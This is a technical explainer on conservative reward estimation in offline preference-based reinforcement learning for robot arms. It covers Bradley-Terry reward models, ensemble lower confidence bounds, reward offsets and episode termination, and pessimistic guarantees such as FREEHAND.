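# Conservative reward estimation in offline preference-based robot learning

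## Learning a robot's reward from comparisons and its policy from recordings

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by giving it a number, the reward, after each step and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total reward. For a physical robot, this raises two problems. Somebody has to write the formula that produces the rewards, which is hard even for a simple job like folding a towel, and the robot has to make a very large number of trials, some of which will break things. Offline preference-based reinforcement learning tries to avoid both problems. People compare pairs of recorded movements and choose the one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how good each recorded moment is. A training algorithm then learns a controller from the recordings, using these predictions as the reward, without any new trials on the robot.

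A reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons will be wrong in places, and a robot trained to maximise a wrong reward can become skilled at the wrong behaviour. Some researchers therefore deliberately underestimate the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. What this can protect against depends on how the reward and then the policy are learned, and especially on where policy learning uses the reward model.

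### The task and the recordings

Take one task from Meta-World, a simulated suite of 50 jobs for a robot arm: button-press-topdown, in which the arm has to press a button from above. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states $S$ (where the gripper and the button are), a set of actions $A$ (small movements of the gripper), transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the arm got there. The controller, or policy, $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training aims at the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

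$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the learner never controls the arm. It learns from a fixed dataset of transitions, each a triple $(s,a,s')$ containing the state, the action the arm took, and the next state. Ordinary offline RL datasets also include a reward for every triple, but preference-based datasets do not. For *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) recorded the button task by training an arm through trial and error in the simulator and keeping everything it did until it succeeded in roughly half of its attempts. The data therefore include many clumsy attempts and some competent presses. A whole recorded run is called a trajectory,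 and a short excerpt from one is called a segment (25 steps long in their experiments).

### From comparisons to a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write the procedure out as an algorithm, which runs roughly like this:

1. Cut the recordings into segments and pick a pair.
2. Ask a person which of the two is better.
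3. Train the reward model on all the answers so far, and go back for another pair until the budget of questions runs out.
4. Run the finished reward model over every recorded transition and write its output into the missing reward column.
5. Run any offline RL algorithm on the completed dataset.

The algorithm can select pairs at random or choose informative ones. To find informative pairs, Shin and colleagues measure disagreement within an ensemble of reward models trained on the same labels from different random initial weights. If a fraction $p$ of the models ranks one segment higher, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the ensemble splits evenly. Very few comparisons can be enough. In a small simulated maze, with a dataset of a million transitions, they came close to the result obtained with the true reward after 15 comparisons, though 15 were not enough in a larger maze.

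Step 3 needs a rule that connects a person's answer to the network's output. Nearly everybody uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of its outputs over the steps of segment $\sigma$. Then the predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is

$$\hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma_1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma_1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma_2)}$$

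which depends only on the difference between the two sums. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs:

$$L=-\big[(1-l)\log \hat P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)+l\,\log \hat P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1)\big]$$

Choi and colleagues set the label $l$ to 0 if the person prefers the first segment, 1 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the gripper comes down onto the button in segment 1 and drifts off to the side in segment 2, and the untrained reward model gives the segments reward sums of 2.0 and 3.0. The predicted probability $\hat P$ that a person prefers segment 1 is $1/(1+e^{1})$, about 0.27. The person does prefer it, so $l=0$ and the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. The slope of the loss is $\hat P-(1-l)$, or $-0.73$, with respect to the first sum and $+0.73$ with respect to the second. A gradient descent step of size 1, applied directly to the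 sums for simplicity, moves them to 2.73 and 2.27. The predicted probability rises to 0.61 and the loss falls to 0.49. If the person had called it a tie, the same step would have moved each sum only 0.23 towards the other.

In practice, an update changes the network's weights rather than the sums themselves, which can introduce errors. The label doesn't identify which of the 25 steps led to the preference, so the update applies to all of them. Because the same weights produce every prediction, the update also changes predictions for states that appear in no comparison, and nobody checks those changes. The labels also can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, because the difference between two segments of equal length, and therefore the predicted preference, stays the same. This is harmless if all episodes last equally long, but if some end early, a positive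 constant rewards the robot for keeping the episode going.

In most published experiments, a program replaces the human labeller and compares the two segments by their true reward. The experimenter later scores the policy with this same reward, which the learner never sees. In Choi and colleagues' set-up, the true reward runs from 0 to 10 per step, so a segment can collect up to 250, and the program declares a tie when two segments differ by less than 12.5. The results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in real use, because human labellers get tired and change their minds.

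The learned reward can be poor. On the button task, an offline RL algorithm succeeded in 88% of attempts with the true reward, but in only 10% with a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons and 9% with one trained on 1,000. Part of the error came from the fitting, since success rose to 33% when Choi and colleagues trained the reward model for 5,000 passes instead of 300 over the same 500 labels. On another task, opening a drawer, the success rate was 98% with a reward learned from 500 comparisons and 100% with the true reward.

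### Why recordings alone lead to overvalued actions

The second stage has a difficulty of its own, which would remain if the reward were perfect. Most offline RL algorithms learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. They train it by making each value agree with the one that comes next. For a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ the target is

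$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')$$

The states $s$ and $s'$ and the action $a$ come from the recordings, but the action $a'$ comes from the policy being trained and may be unlike any action in the recordings.

Let $s'$ be the moment when the gripper hovers over the button, and suppose the recordings contain two actions there, continuing down, with an estimated value of 6, and drifting left, with 3. Nobody recorded a violent jerk upwards, so no data constrain the network's estimate for it, which might be 9. The policy is trained to choose the action with the highest estimated value, so it now favours the jerk, and the target for the preceding step includes $0.99\times 9$ instead of $0.99\times 6$. The next round of updates carries the error back another step. An online learner would try the jerk, miss the button and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try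 it. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Levine, Kumar and colleagues, reproduces an experiment in which a standard online algorithm was trained on fixed recordings of a simulated running robot. Its performance first improved and then collapsed. More data did not generally prevent the collapse, which suggests that the cause is not ordinary overfitting.

### Kinds of pessimism

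The remedies go under the name of pessimism: treat what the data do not cover as if it were bad.

One way is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour by limiting some measure of distance between the two. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the recordings come from an arm that moved at random, limiting this divergence forces the new policy to stay fairly random too, although the data would support a much better one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore favours limits that rule out only actions outside the data support (the states and actions that occur in the data with positive probability) and leave the policy free to concentrate on the best remaining actions.

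Another way is to leave the policy alone and lower the values. The algorithm can train several value functions and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from their mean, or add a term to the training loss that pushes down the values of unrecorded actions.

One can also subtract a penalty from the reward for uncertain transitions, where the data are sparse. In a small environment with discrete states, the penalty can shrink as $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the data, so the penalty for a pair seen 100 times is a tenth of the penalty for a pair seen once. A robot arm hardly ever repeats a state exactly, so the disagreement among learned models has to replace the count.

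A low estimate of the learned reward is meant to account for uncertainty about what people want, which these penalties do not address. For example, the recordings may contain thousands of very similar transitions in which the gripper rests against the button's housing. The physics of that behaviour is then well known and the penalties are close to zero, even if none of the comparisons included it.

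The common algorithms in this field combine the remedies in different ways. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) sorts several of them by the kind of pessimism they use.

- Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a policy to copy the recorded actions and ignores reward altogether. Small mistakes take it into unfamiliar states where it makes more: with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the recorded states, the best general bound on mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$.
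- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) also copies recorded actions, but gives exponentially more weight to those with better estimated outcomes. If every reward is zero it turns into BC, as Shin and colleagues show.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the loss that lowers the values of actions the data do not contain.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking for the value of unrecorded actions in the first place. It estimates how well the better recorded actions turn out and then copies them with weights, much as AWR does.
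- Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) pairs the policy with a value function chosen, among those that fit the data tolerably, to make the policy come out as badly as possible against the recorded behaviour.
- Pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI) works in a similar way but takes the lowest plausible value of the policy itself, with no comparison to the recorded behaviour.

Li and colleagues single out ATAC and PSPI as provably pessimistic. They describe IQL as not explicitly pessimistic, though it can behave as if it were.

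### Where the reward model is consulted

All six of these methods are model-free, which means that they do not learn a simulation of the world. Except for BC, which doesn't use rewards, they use the reward model only to assign a reward to each recorded transition, and it could be deleted afterward. When the policy being trained proposes a jerk that nobody recorded, the overvaluation comes from $Q$, not the reward model. Errors in the learned reward can enter only at recorded transitions, but they spread because the value function passes an inflated reward back to the states that lead up to it. If the reward model gives too much reward for hovering beside the button, and the recordings contain hovering, the policy may well learn to hover.

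A model-based method first fits a dynamics model, a network that predicts $s'$ from $s$ and $a$. It can then start from a recorded state, let the policy act inside the dynamics model for some steps, and add these imagined transitions to the training data. Each imagined transition needs a reward that no recording can supply, so the method has to query the reward model at states and actions that may be far from any comparison and that a real arm might never reach. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates there. For example, the gripper might strike the panel from the side at full speed, and the reward model, with nothing similar among its labels, might return a high reward. The dynamics model may also be wrong about the same event. MOPO, a model-based algorithm, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty in the dynamics, but its original form assumes the reward is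 known.

In a model-free method, a low estimate of the learned reward therefore changes the relative value of the robot's recorded behaviors. In a model-based method, it also has to discourage the policy from entering states where neither the recordings nor the comparisons give any guidance. An experiment with one kind of method is therefore rather weak evidence about the other.

### Two sources of test data

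Most of the evidence comes from two simulated collections. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) pairs each task with a dataset, typically of a million steps, and a simulator for scoring the finished policy. In its best-known tasks, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker or a "half-cheetah" learns to move. The datasets are named after their source. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, and "medium" data from one whose training stopped partway. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training to the medium level, which for the walker is only about 100,000 steps, and "medium-expert" mixes expert demonstrations with an equal amount of weaker data. D4RL also includes manipulation tasks, with human demonstrations of a robot arm in a kitchen and of a 24-jointed hand that hammers nails and opens doors.

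To put the tasks on one scale, Fu and colleagues define

$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{expert score}-\text{random score}}$$

If random actions earn 20 points on a task and the expert earns 3,220, a policy that earns 1,620 has a normalised score of 50. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. The expert is an agent trained by online reinforcement learning for locomotion, a hand-designed controller for the mazes, and an estimate of the highest possible score for the kitchen, so a score of 60 is not equally good in every domain. A score of 0 corresponds to random movement rather than to learning without reward information. BC uses no reward and can still score far above 0, so a high score alone is not evidence that the reward contributed anything.

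Meta-World results are easier to interpret because they give the percentage of attempts that succeed, but Meta-World provides simulated tasks, so research groups record their own data. Li and colleagues used 110 trajectories per task, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with added noise, and tested on 50 new goals. Choi and colleagues used the training histories described above and, for a few tasks, a second mixture that included expert runs, random runs and runs from unrelated tasks. On the box-closing task, IQL with the true reward succeeded in 93% of attempts after training on the histories and 65% after training on the mixture.

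## How a conservative reward estimate is computed and what it guarantees

An ordinary reward model returns one number for each recorded step, and the number looks the same whether fifty similar comparisons support it or none. A conservative estimate subtracts something for the missing evidence. The general recipe, as *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives it, is to choose the option with the highest value of

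$$\text{estimate}-\alpha\cdot\text{uncertainty},\qquad \alpha>0$$

which is a lower confidence bound (LCB). A learner that can still run trials does the opposite: it adds the uncertainty, and so tries the options it knows least about.

If the robot makes only a single choice, the argument for the LCB fits on one line. Let $R(a)$ be the true reward of option $a$, let $a^*$ be the best option, and let $R^-(a)$ be a lower bound that holds for every option. The robot picks $\hat a$, the option with the highest lower bound. Then

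$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(a^*)$$

The left inequality holds because $R^-(\hat a)$ is at most $R(\hat a)$, and the right one because no option has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best option's true reward and its lower bound. This gap doesn't depend on errors about the other options, however large they are. A robot that follows the plain estimates has no such guarantee, because a large overestimate of any option's reward can lead the robot to choose that option. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents it as a general lesson that, with lower bounds, the data have to cover the best option well but needn't cover everything.

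*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) simulates a choice among three options, the worst of which has the noisiest reward estimate. The starting policy chose uniformly among them. Optimising on the estimates alone made the policy worse in 39% of cases. Using the variances as well, to give noisy estimates less weight, reduced this to under 1%. However, the simulation supplied the exact variances, which nobody has for a neural reward model.

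### Low estimates from an ensemble

In practice the uncertainty usually comes from the disagreement within an ensemble of $M$ reward models $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_M$. The most common estimate subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean:

$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)-k\,u(s,a),\qquad \bar r=\frac1M\sum_i \hat r_i,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_i(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

For example, suppose segment A has a mean of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.3, and segment B has a mean of 0.6 and a deviation of 0.05. With $k=0$, A scores 0.2 higher than B. Each unit increase in $k$ lowers A's score by 0.3 and B's by 0.05, so A's lead shrinks by 0.25 per unit and B ranks higher once $k$ exceeds $0.2/0.25=0.8$. With $k=1$, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.55. With $k=2$, the scores are 0.20 and 0.50.

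There are several alternatives:

- The ensemble minimum, $\min_i \hat r_i(s,a)$.
- A low quantile. Sort the $M$ outputs from lowest to highest and take, say, the one that 40% of the outputs do not exceed.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the outputs up to that quantile. It reacts to how bad the lowest outputs are, which a quantile does not.
- The mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the largest gap between any two members, $\bar r-\lambda\max_{i,j}|\hat r_i-\hat r_j|$. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this penalty in their algorithm Sim-OPRL.

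These estimators can disagree about the same segment. A mean of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.3 could come from four members that output 0.95 and one that outputs 0.2, or from four that output 0.65 and one that outputs 1.4. If one of B's members outputs 0.5 and the other four output 0.625, B has a mean of 0.6 and a deviation of 0.05.

| Estimate | A, one member low | A, one member high | B |
|---|---|---|---|
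| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus one deviation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 40% quantile (second lowest) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 40% CVaR (mean of lowest two) | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.563 |

An unusually high output raises the standard deviation as much as an equally distant low one, so the mean minus one deviation penalizes A even when four members score it at 0.65 and the fifth scores it higher. Choosing by the minimum selects A in that case but rejects it when one of the five members scores it low. That single low score does not affect the quantile.

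The minimum also becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the expected minimum lies 1.16 deviations below the mean with five members and 1.54 with ten, so choosing the ensemble size for computing reasons also changes the degree of caution. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one deviation on ensembles of five reward models for language models, and found the minimum inferior overall. Subtracting $k$ deviations from the mean makes the degree of caution explicit. Under a normal distribution with the correct deviation, the bound holds for a given segment 84% of the time with $k=1$ and 95% of the time with $k=1.64$. The one-line argument requires a stronger guarantee, because the bound has to hold for whichever option scores highest, and among thousands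 of options some bounds will fail.

It also matters whether the penalty applies to single steps or to whole segments. Suppose one ensemble member assigns rewards of 1 and 0 to a two-step segment and another assigns 0 and 1. Both totals are 1, but taking the minimum at each step gives 0 and 0, so the segment's estimate falls to 0. Such disagreement is likely to be common with preference data, because a label constrains the sum over 25 steps and leaves the split among them largely open. Writing a penalised reward into each row of the dataset lets any offline RL algorithm use it, but it can penalise uncertainty that doesn't affect which segment is better.

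An estimate of another kind does without an ensemble. Collect every reward function $r$ that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one does, call this confidence set $\mathcal R$, and value each policy by the worst of them:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R} J(\pi;r)$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward $r$. The worst reward can differ from one policy to the next, so no single column of rewards in the dataset can represent it. Most of the theory concerns this version.

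### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding a constant to every output of a reward model does not change how it compares segments of equal length, so such comparisons cannot determine the constant. For a single reward model, this matters only if episodes can end early. In an ensemble, each member can end up with a different constant, and the differences between the constants can be mistaken for uncertainty.

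Suppose three ensemble members give segments A and B the scores (1, 0), (6, 5) and (−4, −5). Each scores A exactly 1 higher than B, so all three would make identical predictions. Yet the standard deviation of A's score is about 4.1. The third member gives the lowest score for both segments, and would for almost any segment, so taking the minimum in effect uses only one arbitrary member.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the size of the effect in reward models for language models. They trained ten reward models identically and scored the same answers with all of them, on a scale from 1 to 20. On a set of reasoning questions, the ten scores for the better answer had an average variance of 4.71, while the difference between the scores for the better and worse answers had a variance of 0.09. If the errors on the two answers had been independent, the difference would have varied more than a single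 score, so nearly all of the apparent disagreement was a shared offset. On chat questions, the variance was 4.22 for the better answer's score and 2.37 for the difference, so the scores also reflected disagreement about the preferences themselves.

In those language-model comparisons, both answers respond to the same prompt, so the constant can vary between prompts and distort the penalty differently for each. A robot's comparisons usually connect segments from many different states, which leaves one constant per step for each member and makes the damage easier to overlook. Segments A and B had deviations of 0.3 and 0.05. If the members also have random offsets with a deviation of 4, unrelated to their other disagreements, the variances add and the measured deviations become $\sqrt{16+0.09}=4.011$ and $\sqrt{16+0.0025}=4.000$. The difference between the two penalties falls from 0.25 per unit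 of $k$ to 0.011, and the ranking now flips only at a $k$ of about 18. The penalty is now large but almost the same everywhere, so it barely distinguishes segments the members disagree about from those they agree on.

One remedy is to hold the outputs near zero during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the loss,

$$\eta\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat r(x,y^+)+\hat r(x,y^-))^2\big]$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and the rejected answer to prompt $x$, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. This pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero and leaves their difference free to grow. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which answers to label, trains its ensemble with a similar centring term for the same reason.

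Normalising after training is simpler still, and only requires subtracting each member's average reward over the dataset from its rewards. Many implementations would also divide by the member's standard deviation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73%, so rescaling can discard information about how firmly the labels support a ranking. However, if a program produces perfectly consistent labels without ties, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, and the scale mostly reflects how long training lasted. In that case, dividing by the standard deviation may do more good than harm.

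One can also avoid single scores and measure the uncertainty of differences. Choose a reference segment $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ and compute

$$u(\sigma\,|\,\sigma_{\text{ref}})=\text{standard deviation over } i \text{ of } \big[\hat R_i(\sigma)-\hat R_i(\sigma_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

in which each member's constant cancels. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) builds its penalty relative to a reference in this way. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) moves the bound to the preference probability instead, subtracting the uncertainty from $\hat P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)$, and constants have no effect on that probability in the first place.

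### Low rewards and episodes that end early

Subtracting a penalty lowers the overall level of the reward, even after the members have been centred. This is a problem when an episode can end early, as it does when the simulated hopper falls over, because offline RL algorithms assign zero value to everything after such an ending.

Suppose the ensemble gives an upright step a mean reward of 0.4 with a deviation of 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying upright forever is worth $0.4/0.01=40$, so the hopper should stay up. With $k=2$, the reward per step becomes $0.4-0.5=-0.1$, and staying upright is worth −10. Falling gives perhaps one bad step and then no further reward or penalty, so the policy does better by falling, even if every member of the ensemble rates upright steps above fallen ones. Uncorrected offsets make this problem worse. Offsets with a deviation of 4 would take about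 4 off every step at $k=1$, and the policy would fail on any task where episodes can end early.

Shifting all the penalised rewards up until they are positive brings back the opposite incentive, to prolong the episode regardless of what else happens. One way to set the zero point would be to extend an episode that ends in a fall to full length by repeating its final state, have people compare such segments with others, and use the learned reward of the fallen state instead of the zero otherwise assumed after the fall. All episodes would then have equal length, so adding a constant to the reward would again not change which policy is best.

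Theoretical results on pessimism in preference learning mostly avoid the issue by assuming a fixed number of steps. Pace and colleagues make the same assumption, although some of the environments in their experiments have termination conditions. An experiment on hopping or walking tasks can therefore fail, or even succeed, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood with linear rewards

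How far can one prove that a conservative estimate helps? Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for rewards that are linear in known features:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$$

$\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the situation, such as the gripper's speed and its distance from the button, and $\theta$ is the list of unknown weights. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable. Minimising the cross-entropy loss finds these weights. The analysis begins with single actions instead of long trajectories.

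What the data reveal about $\theta$ depends on which feature differences the comparisons contained. Zhu and colleagues summarise these in a matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top,\qquad x_i=\phi(s^i,a^i_1)-\phi(s^i,a^i_0)$$

for $n$ comparisons between actions $a_0^i$ and $a_1^i$. If many pairs differed in speed, $\Sigma$ is large in the direction of speed. If no pair did, it is zero there. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

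$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\; f,\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}+\lambda B^2}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true list of weights, $B$ limits its length, $C$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible, and $\kappa$ depends on the range of the rewards. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, narrow in directions that the comparisons tested and long in the others. This ellipsoid is the confidence set.

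The next step is to find, for each policy, the worst weights in the ellipsoid. For linear rewards there is a closed formula. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector under policy $\pi$ and $v$ is a fixed reference vector, the pessimistic value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}$$

This is again an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty, so in the linear case the lowest reward in a confidence set equals the LCB. Here the uncertainty is computed from the features of the compared pairs, whereas an ensemble requires training several models and measuring their spread.

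Subtracting the reference vector $v$ accounts for the added constant. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The actions differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first. Without a reference, the square root for the first action is about 10 when $\lambda=0.01$, and it grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v=(1,0)$, only the second feature remains and the square root is never above 1. Subtracting $v$ doesn't change which policy is best. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

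The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest pessimistic value then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; C f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)}$$

where $C$ is again just a constant. With a suitable $\lambda$, the factor $f$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The square root is the coverage condition, and as in the single-choice argument it involves only the best policy $\pi^*$. The comparisons have to include differences in the features that set the best policy apart from the reference. It doesn't matter if they are useless for judging bad policies.

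Plain maximum likelihood lacks this property. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that picks the best action under $\hat\theta$ loses at least 0.1 on average however many comparisons there are, while the pessimistic policy's loss goes to zero. Suppose, for example, that one action appears in a single comparison, against the best action, and its true reward is lower by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller will still prefer it 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood rates it as high as the limits on $\theta$ allow, and the policy picks it. Ten thousand more comparisons among the other actions would not help, whereas the LCB for an action with one comparison stays low. In simulations of the four-action problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, $\hat\theta$ improved steadily in the directions the data covered, but the policy based on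 it stayed bad. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case over problems with a given degree of coverage, no other method can beat the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor.

The result extends to trajectories. Each $\phi$ becomes a sum of features over the steps, and the average is over the states and actions the policy would visit. This calculation assumes known transition probabilities.

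The formula cannot be used with a neural network, because a neural network has no fixed features. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm "may not be directly implementable" in that case, and name conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and adversarially trained actor critic as heuristic approximations. This seems too generous, because such methods are conservative about actions missing from the recordings but not about recorded actions that nobody compared.

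### FREEHAND and general reward functions

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of linearity. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, works with any class of reward functions, including neural networks, and the reward may depend on a whole trajectory $\tau$ instead of being a sum of per-step rewards. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Find the reward function $\hat r$ in the class that makes the $n$ observed answers most probable.
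2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood falls short of that of $\hat r$ by at most a margin $\zeta$. These form the confidence set $\mathcal R$.
3. Return the policy that does best under its own least favourable reward, measured against a reference:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big)$$

The distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ can be any known distribution over trajectories. Zhan and colleagues recommend one of the two from which the compared trajectories came.

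A small example shows why the reference has to be there. Suppose two reward functions remain in the confidence set, and they assign these returns to a policy that presses the button, a policy that hovers beside it, and the recorded behaviour:

| | Press | Hover | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| $r_2$ | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Without a reference, the worst return is 3 for pressing and 4 for hovering, so hovering ranks higher. Both numbers come from $r_2$, only because its returns are lower overall. Adding 10 to every return under $r_2$ leaves all comparisons between trajectories unchanged, but the worst returns become 8 and 5, so pressing ranks higher. With the recorded behaviour's return subtracted, the worst gain is 2 for pressing and 1 for hovering, both before and after the change. The labels constrain only differences between trajectories' returns, so only a difference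 can have a meaningful worst case. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same reason when it adopts this confidence set.

The guarantee compares $\hat\pi$ with a target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, which may be the best policy or any other. Write $e_r(\tau,\tau')$ for the error that a reward function $r$ makes about the lead of one trajectory over another, $[r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau')]-[r(\tau)-r(\tau')]$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. The coverage coefficient is

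$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\,[e_r(\tau,\tau')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_0,\,\tau'\sim\mu_1}\,[e_r(\tau,\tau')^2]}}\right\}$$

with $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ the distributions of the compared trajectories. The denominator is the typical error on pairs like those that people labelled. The numerator is how far $r$ underrates the target policy's lead over the reference. A large $C_r$ therefore means that some reward function could fit the labelled pairs almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the target. Overrating the target doesn't count. With probability at least $1-\delta$, FREEHAND achieves

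$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; c\,C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of reward functions. For linear rewards $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of features, and the bound then agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

Most of the proof is the single-choice argument again. Let $g(\pi,r)$ stand for the bracket in the max-min formula. If the true reward lies in $\mathcal R$, which Zhan and colleagues show is very likely for a suitable margin $\zeta$, then

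$$g(\pi_{\text{tar}},r^*)-g(\hat\pi,r^*)\;\le\; g(\pi_{\text{tar}},r^*)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}g(\hat\pi,r)\;\le\; g(\pi_{\text{tar}},r^*)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}g(\pi_{\text{tar}},r)$$

The reference terms on the left cancel, leaving the loss. The right side is the error in the target's lead when it is computed with one reward function from the confidence set. Every function in the set fits the labelled pairs about as well as the true reward function does, so its error on those pairs is small, and $C_r$ converts that small error into a bound on its error for the target.

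If the target is the reference itself, $C_r$ is zero and the bound becomes $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\mu_{\text{ref}})$. The learned policy is then no worse than the behaviour that produced the recordings, whatever the coverage. This guarantee may be the most useful part of the theorem for a physical robot. In practice, estimating the reference's average reward from samples adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$.

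The factor $\kappa$ can be very large. For the Bradley-Terry model it is about $e^{r_{\max}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward of a trajectory. This is about 150 for a maximum of 5 and about 22,000 for a maximum of 10. The factor grows so quickly because answers become nearly unanimous when two trajectories differ greatly in reward. The better trajectory is preferred 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, and telling these apart takes a great many labels. If rewards add up over a long trajectory, the bound grows exponentially with the trajectory's length. The bound describes how the error scales with coverage and the number of labels, but it shouldn't be used to calculate how many labels are required.

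The coverage requirement is also stricter than in ordinary offline RL. With recorded rewards, the data generally only need to contain each step of the good policy reasonably often. If the labels are on whole trajectories, good trajectories must also be reasonably frequent in the data, unless the class of reward functions is restricted. If each step is twice as likely under the good policy as in the data, a trajectory of 20 such steps can be $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering single steps is not sufficient, even when the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards.

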